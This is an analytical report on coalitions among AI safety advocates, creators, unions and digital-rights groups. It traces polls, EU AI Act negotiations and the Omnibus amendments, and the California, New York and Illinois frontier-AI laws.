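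Trends in polls are more trustworthy than levels, provided that the pollster keeps the wording the same. Heatmap Pro asked an identical question four times in a year, and opposition to a data center near people's homes rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in February, about 70 percent in May and 75 percent the following August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Part of the reason is probably that the share of people who blamed data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28 to 53 percent between August and May, as Meyer reports in *The Backlash to the Boom* (2026). In May, 40 percent also said they would strongly support a temporary national pause in construction.

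### What people would give up

Legislators can rarely pass everything that polls well, so the most useful survey would ask people to choose between provisions. Public First and ITIF asked people to choose between considerations about data centers. In the published results (2026), resources and costs came first, and people cared more about a data center's water use than the permanent jobs it would bring. But the choices were all about how to build a data center, and none involved limits on AI models.

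*Pulse* found that people agreed, by an average of 1.0 on the same scale, with concentrating on ethical problems over more speculative harms. They agreed more strongly with concern about ethics alone, so the contrast put some people off. But on balance they accepted it, which hints that safety advocates' provisions about models would be at risk if the public had to drop something. However, "speculative" is not a neutral word, and after 2026 fewer people might apply it to an AI system escaping control.

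Masley, in a second essay on AI safety and the backlash, worries that voters won't see any need to choose. If they regard a data center moratorium as the toughest possible position on AI, a politician who supports one has already satisfied them. A bill on frontier models would then look like a needless second attempt at the same problem. He isn't confident about this, and many voters may want both. But a voter who tells a pollster that the government has done "too little" hasn't said what would be enough. A legislature could respond by requiring companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, a rule that 93 percent of Oregonians wanted, more than wanted safety tests.

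Researchers could settle much of this by using Lundgren and Tallberg's method with different features. They could ask people to choose between bills with different combinations of audits of frontier models, payments to artists, protections for children, limits on data centers and preemption of state law, then compare the choices of people who trust AI companies with those of people who don't. This would apply the separate-deal test to the public, for example by showing how many parents would accept a strong child safety law that didn't regulate frontier models.

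## The EU AI Act: shared letters, separate demands

In a single law, the AI Act of 2024, EU legislators had to settle questions about audits of powerful models, protections for artists and checks on government algorithms. Pollsters haven't made people choose between such measures. Safety advocates, creators and digital rights groups each wanted something different from the Act, but they sometimes signed the same letters. The Act is therefore a good test of whether they would also defend one another's provisions.

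The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI and impose strict rules on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, then wrote their own versions. In the second half of 2023, the three institutions negotiated a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues.

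### The plan to let developers regulate themselves

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and didn't fit a draft law that regulated AI by its use. It runs on a *foundation model*, which learns from a very broad range of data and can serve many purposes, some harmless and some dangerous. In June 2023 Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of all such models. According to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, developers would have had to show the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data.

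By late October the negotiators were close to a compromise that would impose the strictest duties only on the most powerful models. In the second week of November, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for any foundation model, and Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies. The startups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, feared that regulation would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors.

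In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" as their alternative, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would write model cards, which describe how a model works, what it can do and its limits. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce some later if companies broke the code. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself.

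This would have been close to a total defeat for safety advocates, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whatever its official purpose. Creators had a different reason to object. Companies use their work to train models, before anyone applies those models to anything, so a law about applications would miss the creators' main complaint.

### Who resisted

About two weeks before the final talks, 12 organizations signed a letter that appears in Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. Avaaz runs online petitions and claimed that nearly 240,000 Europeans supported this one. The signatories included Corporate Europe Observatory, the public-service union federation EPSU, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and AI Forensics, which investigates algorithms. The Future of Life Institute was the only safety organization among them.

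The letter asked negotiators to keep compulsory *fundamental rights impact assessments* for every high-risk use of AI, public or private. An organization would have to work out how a system might harm people's rights before using it, and consult the people affected. The letter also asked negotiators not to accept voluntary codes as sufficient regulation of general-purpose AI, the term that later replaced "foundation models" in the law. The letter mentioned harm to jobs, privacy, freedom and life, but not extinction.

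The Future of Life Institute therefore signed in support of a provision that does little to prevent a catastrophe. A hospital or welfare office can carefully assess the effects of its software without making the most advanced models safer. By the signature test, this is real convergence, but on a provision that mattered mainly to the other side.

The Future of Life Institute's own article, *Protect the EU AI Act*, had different priorities. It warned that models could give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens, and called for compulsory testing by both developers and outsiders. It didn't mention rights impact assessments. But it also used arguments that would appeal to people with no interest in pathogens. It pointed out that exempting the large developers would leave small companies responsible for faults in models they hadn't built, a complaint it credited to a business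 association representing 45,000 enterprises. It also noted that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, signed alongside the institute even though it distrusted the safety advocates' message. During the negotiations, it wrote that the focus on existential risk was "useful to Big Tech firms" because it gave them political access and distracted from present harms. But in the same investigation it also used safety advocates' evidence, quoting a report in which The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on the governance of advanced AI, accused companies of racing to build systems they themselves called dangerous.

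Accountability researchers wanted binding rules too. In Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says large models need "more scrutiny, not less", and a researcher from DAIR wants the law to cover a broader range of companies. AI Now and DAIR both criticize safety advocates' warnings.

As early as April 2023, authors' and performers' organizations asked for regulation of generative AI at every stage, "with particular focus on providers of foundation models", according to Hausfeld's *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023). Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* reports that on November 23, about fifteen organizations of journalists, translators, scriptwriters and songwriters asked for proof that companies had trained their systems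 lawfully. In a statement published by CIAM, an international council of music creators, creators said they were "deeply alarmed" by light self-regulation for foundation models.

Human rights organizations also wanted foundation models covered, but they focused mostly on how governments use AI. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* listed the regulation of foundation models among the "vital issues" still open, along with the use of AI in policing, migration and national security. Later, on November 29, 16 groups asked the Council to restrict AI in law enforcement, migration control and national security, according to EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023). On December 8, during the long final session, 70 groups and 34 experts wrote "Do not trade away our rights!" in a letter opposing the legalization of dangerous police AI, according to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn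 AI Act negotiators* (2023).

That was a sensible use of their time. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports strong disagreement over law enforcement in the last hours of the session. But that focus also meant that rights groups and safety advocates were mostly working on different chapters when negotiators could trade one chapter for another.

### What defeated the exemption

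ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, ran its own campaign in November and December 2023. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* says the campaign drew media and public attention to the exemption and defeated it. The final law does regulate these models, so the exemption was defeated, but it is much harder to show that ControlAI caused that.

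Parliament had rejected the exemption from the beginning. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of its members, says in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that on the day of the walkout he thought the law had at most a 10 percent chance of passing. France, Germany and Italy could block binding rules in the Council, but they couldn't pass a law without Parliament. Both sides wanted a deal before the June 2024 European elections.

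The Commission proposed a text on November 19. As Kohn and van Neerven describe it, developers of general-purpose models would document how their models worked, and models posing a "systemic risk", measured initially by computing power, would face additional monitoring duties. The final law has recognizably the same structure, and ControlAI's campaign was less than three weeks old when the Commission proposed it. The Commission's text didn't mention penalties, though, so later pressure may have helped make the duties enforceable.

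OpenAI's board had just removed Sam Altman as chief executive, which may also have helped. Silicon UK says this gave the talks renewed urgency. Such sudden upheaval at an AI company also made self-regulation harder to defend. Parliament's refusal probably mattered most, and nobody can separate ControlAI's contribution from those of Avaaz, the creators and everyone else lobbying for the same result.

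The groups also disagree about who won. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) described the same text as a major victory for the companies, because negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights, and kept only transparency rules for most models. Mistral's director, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable". The two judgments are compatible because the groups wanted different things. The compromise preserved the rules for the most powerful models that ControlAI needed, but dropped the risk checks that Corporate Europe Observatory wanted on all the other models as well.

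### Articles 27, 53 and 55

The finished Act has something for each group. The table lists the three articles that best match their demands.

| Article | Who has to do what | Who mainly wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system | Rights groups |
| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content | Creators |
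| 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | Safety advocates |

None of the groups got everything it asked for. Article 27 does not require assessments from most private companies, although the Avaaz letter had asked for them for all high-risk uses. Article 53 requires a summary of the training content, not a list of works, so an illustrator may still be unable to find out whether a company used a particular drawing. Article 55 applies to few developers, since the law presumes systemic risk only when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

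Articles 53 and 55 are in the same chapter, and self-regulation would have made both non-binding. A songwriter who fought the exemption therefore helped safety advocates, and ControlAI helped songwriters, whether or not either cared about the other's problem. This kind of alliance is easy to maintain because nobody has to do extra work for an ally. It also gives little evidence of what the groups would do if negotiators threatened only one of the two articles.

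Article 27 is a better test because it is in another chapter and applies to organizations that use AI systems. Safety advocates could have defeated the exemption and ignored this article. The Future of Life Institute's signature is good evidence that at least one safety group was willing to ask for it, though signing took very little effort. ControlAI's account of its campaign mentions neither impact assessments nor copyright.

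Support for the creators' article was mixed. Corporate Europe Observatory criticized Google, Microsoft and Meta for trying to remove the requirement to disclose copyrighted training material, so at least one accountability group took the creators' side. But COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) opposed requiring developers to list every item, calling such lists impractical and unnecessary. COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and wider access to culture. Groups that distrust AI companies can disagree about copyright because some of them want works to be easier to reuse.

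Rights groups did plan to work on the safety advocates' article after the law passed. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) advised campaigners and their funders on enforcement. Their priorities included a good template for Article 27 assessments, a public-interest code of practice for general-purpose models, and pressure on the authorities to classify more systems as posing systemic risk. They also wanted researchers to list systemic risks.

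But they didn't want safety advocates' help. The same report advised funders to consider that "longtermist/effective altruism groups" might shift attention away from existing harms. (Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and many work on extinction risk.) The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health and safety, so both sides can cite Article 55 and argue over which tests it requires.

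### The Code of Practice

Much of that competition moved to the Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The Code does not cover Article 27 because that article concerns users of AI systems, not model developers.

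A broad coalition of rightsholders, including creators' organizations, rejected the final measures. It complained that they "fail to address the core concerns" of its members despite its detailed, good-faith engagement, according to *European creators reject AI Act implementation measures*. The coalition judged the measures by how well they protected intellectual property.

Rights and accountability groups mostly objected to how the Commission had produced the Code. In April 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation had found that large companies pressed the Commission to weaken the text. The US government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. On July 9, the day before the Code was published, 43 organizations and nine individuals made the same complaint about industry influence in EDRi's *Open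 Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The joint letter also noted that Corporate Europe Observatory had filed a complaint over a conflict of interest at the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

The Future Society signed that letter, so one safety organization publicly shared the rights groups' view of the process. That is a weaker form of agreement than supporting the same provision. All three sides could say that companies had too much influence over the Code while wanting to influence different chapters themselves. The letter contained no specific demands on copyright or on tests for catastrophic risks.

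The Code's division into chapters also let a company accept one ally's demands and refuse another's. In one small example, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and has to show by other means that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright. Safety advocates hadn't asked for that arrangement and gained nothing at the creators' expense.

### The AI Omnibus

Companies and several governments were already asking to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act that hadn't yet taken effect. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments to simplify the law. Parliament gave final approval on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council agreed on June 29, and the changes took effect on July 27.

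The Omnibus delays impact assessments only implicitly. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the third contains Article 27, which requires the assessments. The rules for general-purpose models are in a different chapter, which kept its dates. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the AI Office's powers to enforce those rules still began in August 2026.

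| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 and other rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | No change |
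| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Rights groups therefore have to wait another 16 months for their article, while creators and safety advocates kept theirs on schedule. A simpler explanation than a separate deal is that the duties on model developers had already applied for months when the Commission made its proposal, while the high-risk rules hadn't started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to the high-risk rules to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The July 2025 letter blamed the late standards mainly on industry. Even if that is true, it doesn't suggest that safety advocates traded anything away.

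Rights groups also lost some smaller points. National bodies that protect fundamental rights must now request a company's documents from the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in each country, instead of from the company directly. Organizations that assess a system's impact may reuse parts of their assessment under data protection law, which could avoid duplicated work or encourage copying and pasting.

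They had one partial success. The Commission wanted to let companies skip registration in a public database if they judged their own systems not to be high-risk. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) describes a February 2026 letter in which 60 organizations, public authorities and individuals opposed this, pointing out that each company would save only about €100. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement, but companies no longer have to enter their reasons for exempting themselves, which is the information a watchdog would most want to check.

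A little-noticed change in the Omnibus affects both creators and safety advocates. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have extended the Code to companies that refused to sign. The Omnibus rewrote the provision without that power. A coalition that defended the whole Act would have had good reason to object, but the rights groups' main letter of 2026 doesn't mention the change.

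Critics disagree about how much the Omnibus matters. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl matched the Commission's wider package of digital proposals to the lobbying positions of large technology companies, according to a summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). Raposo (2026) thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. If Raposo is right, rights groups will probably have to defend Article 27 again before it takes effect.

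### Counting the signatures

One way to look for an alliance is to count the safety organizations that signed successive letters about the Act. The third letter in the table, which EDRi published on April 15, 2026, is an appeal to reject the Omnibus.

| Letter | Organizations | Safety organizations | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avaaz, late 2023 | 12 | 1 (Future of Life Institute) | Impact assessments; no self-regulation of general-purpose AI |
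| EDRi, July 2025 | 43 | 1 (The Future Society) | No delay to the Act and no reopening of it |
| EDRi, April 2026 | 41 | 0 | Rejection of the Omnibus, with objections about high-risk systems and rights bodies |

The share falls from 8 percent to 2 percent to nothing. This might suggest that safety advocates joined the rights groups when their own article was in danger and left when only the rights groups' article was. Amnesty International's *Joint statement* of November 2025 against the wider Digital Omnibus seems to support this. Its 127 signatories include trade unions but no safety organizations.

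But the last two letters in the table differ by only one signature, The Future Society's, and its absence in April may mean very little. Of the 43 organizations on the July letter, 23 didn't sign in April, so a typical signatory was slightly more likely than not to drop out, whatever it thought of the Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the Omnibus's most persistent opponents, is also missing from the April letter.

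We can't tell from a missing signature whether an organization was asked to sign. EDRi coordinates a network of digital rights groups and would naturally ask its members first. The organization that wrote the warning about longtermist groups signed both EDRi letters, so some signatories may not have wanted safety advocates to sign with them. A safety organization could also have objected to the Omnibus in private meetings or in its own letter. The count also depends on how groups are classified, since anyone who considers The Future Society a general AI policy group would find no safety organization on the July letter either.

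The letters can show what each side was willing to support in public. In 2023, a safety organization explicitly asked for impact assessments. In April 2026, when those assessments faced a delay, no safety organization joined the main appeal against it. The two sides did not repeat their earlier convergence, and under a strict definition this counts as a split if safety advocates also ignored the issue elsewhere. Lobbying records would be better evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory found 277 meetings about AI in the registers of members of Parliament for 2023. A similar search for 2026 could show whether safety organizations were lobbying on the Omnibus, although the registers seldom record what anyone asked for.

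No organization of authors, musicians or performers signed any of the three letters, even in 2023, when creators were campaigning against the same exemption in the same weeks. They may have preferred to speak for themselves, as they had since April of that year. By July 2025 they also had a reason to stay away, because COMMUNIA, one of the organizations defending the Act, had opposed the itemized lists of training data.

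## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

Performers' organizations did not sign the European letters, but in California they campaigned openly for a bill that safety advocates had helped to write. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, addressed disasters such as engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on power grids. Several unions, the country's largest feminist organization and well over a hundred Hollywood figures supported it, even though it did nothing about layoffs or digital replicas of actors. It is harder to establish whether they did much more than endorse it.

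### What SB 1047 required and who wrote it

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million of computing power to train. No public model was that large in June 2024, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed the text. Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. It also protected whistleblowers, required outside audits from 2028, and required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify their customers.

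In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, usually by helping to draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that wants the public to share in the benefits of AI. The nonprofit contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics could use without depending on large companies or investors. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the safety advocates, cites anonymous supporters of the bill for its account that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the nonprofit's wish list with theirs.

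Wiener softened the bill in August. According to the sponsors' summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he removed a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division and took model shutdown and deletion off the list of remedies a court could order. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted several changes it had suggested.

### How people with other grievances came to support it

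SEIU California, part of a service workers' union with nearly two million members, had registered its support by June. It was the only union among the 39 supporters on the committee's list, most of which were AI safety groups, startups and investors. Most of the famous supporters came later. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women, wrote to Governor Newsom in September, after the legislature had approved the final text on August 28 and 29.

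The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) published the three letters. SAG-AFTRA mentioned bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, but also its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, thought an AI disaster would do most harm to vulnerable groups, including women, and saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her compared unregulated AI to social media. So did ParentsTogether Action (2024), which complained that parents were "always playing catch up". These groups started with a harm they already knew and came to support a rule about a much larger one, roughly the path that Trippenbach and colleagues later hoped legislators would follow.

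On September 24, more than 125 entertainers, including Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and Shonda Rhimes, sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). They said the bill was about "protecting everyone". The same day, The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that one of the signatories had written the letter. It also reported that SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills, mostly about entertainment, and had never before backed one outside its industry.

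Some of these supporters didn't share the safety advocates' main fear. The comedian Adam Conover said that "a lot of what you hear about the robot uprising is fluff", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and a critic of the bill, concluded that the actors liked anything that "hurts AI" and knew little about catastrophic risk. But a person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that many had read the whole bill and had opinions about specific sections. Ball and The Verge's source each had an interest in how the actors were seen, and they could both be right about different actors.

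In a letter on the website of Nava Voices (2024), the head of the voice actors' association and a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy urged Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data. Neither signatory represented a safety organization, so the letter is evidence that artists would help safety advocates, but not that they would get help in return.

The week before the Hollywood letter, Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters and signed two digital-replica bills the union had fought for. The union could then have lost interest in SB 1047, but its president, its chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board still signed the letter. This resembles an easy version of the separate-deal test, and the union passed. Nobody has reported that Newsom asked for silence on SB 1047 in return, and the union already had its two laws, so it risked only some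 of the governor's goodwill. The Verge's contact said some celebrities felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that the public wouldn't notice a later veto.

### Letters against lobbyists

The sponsors' statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), lists the bill's supporters. The unions among them were SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September, and more than 7,000 signed a petition. SAG-AFTRA also asked its 160,000 members to show their support. This campaigning went further than signing a letter, but a phone call takes a few minutes, and the figures don't include the staff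 time or money any union spent.

On the other side, OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill, and Google and Meta wrote letters against it. Astral Codex Ten attributes more influence to a few wealthy individuals, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. By comparison, J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign. Nobody can prove that donations decided the matter, and Newsom had political debts in Hollywood too. But Conway had been an ally for years, while SAG-AFTRA's letter became public less than three weeks before Newsom's September 30 deadline and the Hollywood letter six days before it.

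Signing against the bill also required little commitment. The committee's list of opposing organizations includes the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which presumably had no long-standing interest in frontier models. Some of the people who risked the most by signing came from inside the AI companies. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a statement of support by current and former employees, and those still at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly contradicting their employers.

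Several opponents had no AI company to protect, including three Democratic members of Congress: Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and the prominent progressive Ro Khanna. Two think tanks, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, signed a letter, reproduced in the Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), that called the harms the bill sought to prevent "theoretical". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would damage open-source AI, although Astral Codex Ten points out that she had also founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Academics were divided, and more than 70 supported the bill, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

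Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and change, worried that the bill would hold them responsible for what other people did with those models. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, said the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make people rely more on proprietary ones. The Assembly committee replied that developers would only need to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, which addresses the concern about a mandatory "kill switch" better than the concern about liability.

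This dispute divides people who distrust large companies. Those who think concentrated power is the main problem may see freely available models as the best remedy, while safety advocates may see the same models as impossible to recall once they prove dangerous. Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took a middle position and offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it.

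### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might prove equally dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

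Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held the view about small models. That is too strong. A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made much the same argument against SB 53, Wiener's next bill, and said it had also been their position on SB 1047. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Still, groups that oppose most AI regulation were unlikely to campaign for a law covering more companies.

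Newsom's complaint about settings and decisions did more harm to the idea of an alliance. Like many accountability groups, he wanted to regulate how people use AI, and he pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Actors had asked for some of those bills. He could therefore satisfy several of the groups opposed to Big Tech and look tough on AI companies while still refusing the safety advocates. The groups didn't intend this, and many of them also asked him to sign SB 1047, but their victories gave him other bills to cite when he vetoed it.

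Public support wasn't enough to save the bill either. Its sponsors claimed that 77 percent of California voters supported it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a separate poll, whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, found Californians in favor by 62 percent to 25.

### SB 53: fewer duties, many supporters

After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host in the effective altruism movement, asked whether safety advocates should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also covered the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics researchers. Dean Ball hoped they wouldn't, and urged them to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much closer to Ball's suggestion. It followed the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto and that Li led with two others.

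The law applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the 10^26 threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model they release. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This partly addresses Leicht's worry about companies keeping their best models to themselves, although the summaries are confidential and don't restrict use of the models.

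Nothing in SB 53 prohibits a release or requires a shutdown capability. Lawmakers also made a series of late changes to meet opponents' objections:

- They deleted independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took whistleblower protection away from contractors.
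- They took assessments of internal risks out of the public reports.

Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. The bill's list of registered supporters has 56 entries, three of them for Encode. It includes the California Federation of Labor Unions, which was also trying to pass workplace AI bills, as well as SEIU California and an Iron Workers council. The list also includes about ten organizations for parents, children or young people, among them Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright.

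SAG-AFTRA and NOW are not on the list. SAG-AFTRA's absence may mean little because the labor federation represents many unions, and both organizations could have helped without registering. But if they had made frontier safety a lasting priority in 2024, they would probably have added their names to a milder bill a year later, since that takes much less effort than the campaign they had joined before.

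Other groups supported SB 53 for reasons that had little to do with what it required. According to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*, the Center for Digital Democracy, Tech Oversight California and others reminded Newsom that policymakers had failed to foresee the harm from social media, and added that millions of young people were already using the most advanced AI systems on large platforms. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it does very little about a chatbot that gives one teenager harmful advice. These groups may have seen it as a first step, or wanted a precedent for regulating the companies.

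Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and told legislators that it would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The company also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its support is therefore reasonably good evidence that SB 53 wouldn't change its behavior very much. It is only weak evidence that the industry would have supported a stronger bill. Anthropic said the benefit was that a company under competitive pressure could no longer quietly abandon its safety program.

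### Did public computing and whistleblower protection bring in partners?

CalCompute clearly brought in one partner, Economic Security California Action, which came up with the idea and sponsored both bills that contained it. Political scientists call this kind of exchange *logrolling*, in which each side supports the other's provision to get its own. The nonprofit also seems to have cared about the rest of the bills. Its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) had a headline about holding Big Tech accountable and mentioned safety guardrails and public computing together.

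It is less clear that CalCompute won over the unions. The June 2024 version required planners to consider its effect on keeping technology workers in public employment, which would interest SEIU, a union with many public employees. SB 53 gives labor organizations three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan the cluster. But SAG-AFTRA's letter was about disasters and deepfakes, and the Iron Workers had no obvious reason to care about academic computing. CalCompute may also be a small reward, because SB 53 establishes the planning body only if the legislature funds it.

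Whistleblower protection appealed mostly to people who were already worried about frontier AI. The Verge reported that it helped win the support of Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees. SB 53's supporters included The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers. When lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, they excluded outside testers and auditors, who may be the first to find something wrong. The three unions remained on the list of supporters. They may have accepted the exclusion, but the committee warned that some groups may not have had time to respond to the changes.

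### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. The bill as passed required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

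Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law much closer to California's. City & State (2025) describes her proposed changes as a complete rewrite that legislators at first couldn't accept. Legislators strengthened parts of her version before she signed the bill on December 19, on condition that they pass the agreed amendments in the new year. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, judge that the deal considerably reduced the law's reach. The deal also added a state office to receive companies' reports. Legislators introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the reported start date and warns that the Justice Department might challenge the law.

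When Hochul announced the law, she told the public that the federal government didn't care about protecting them from AI and that she did. Governor JB Pritzker used similar language when he signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. He said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, presumably two of the actors he meant, had supported the bill. Both governors presented a frontier safety law as a defense of ordinary people against powerful companies, which suggests that the public's anger was useful to them even where it had little effect on the text.

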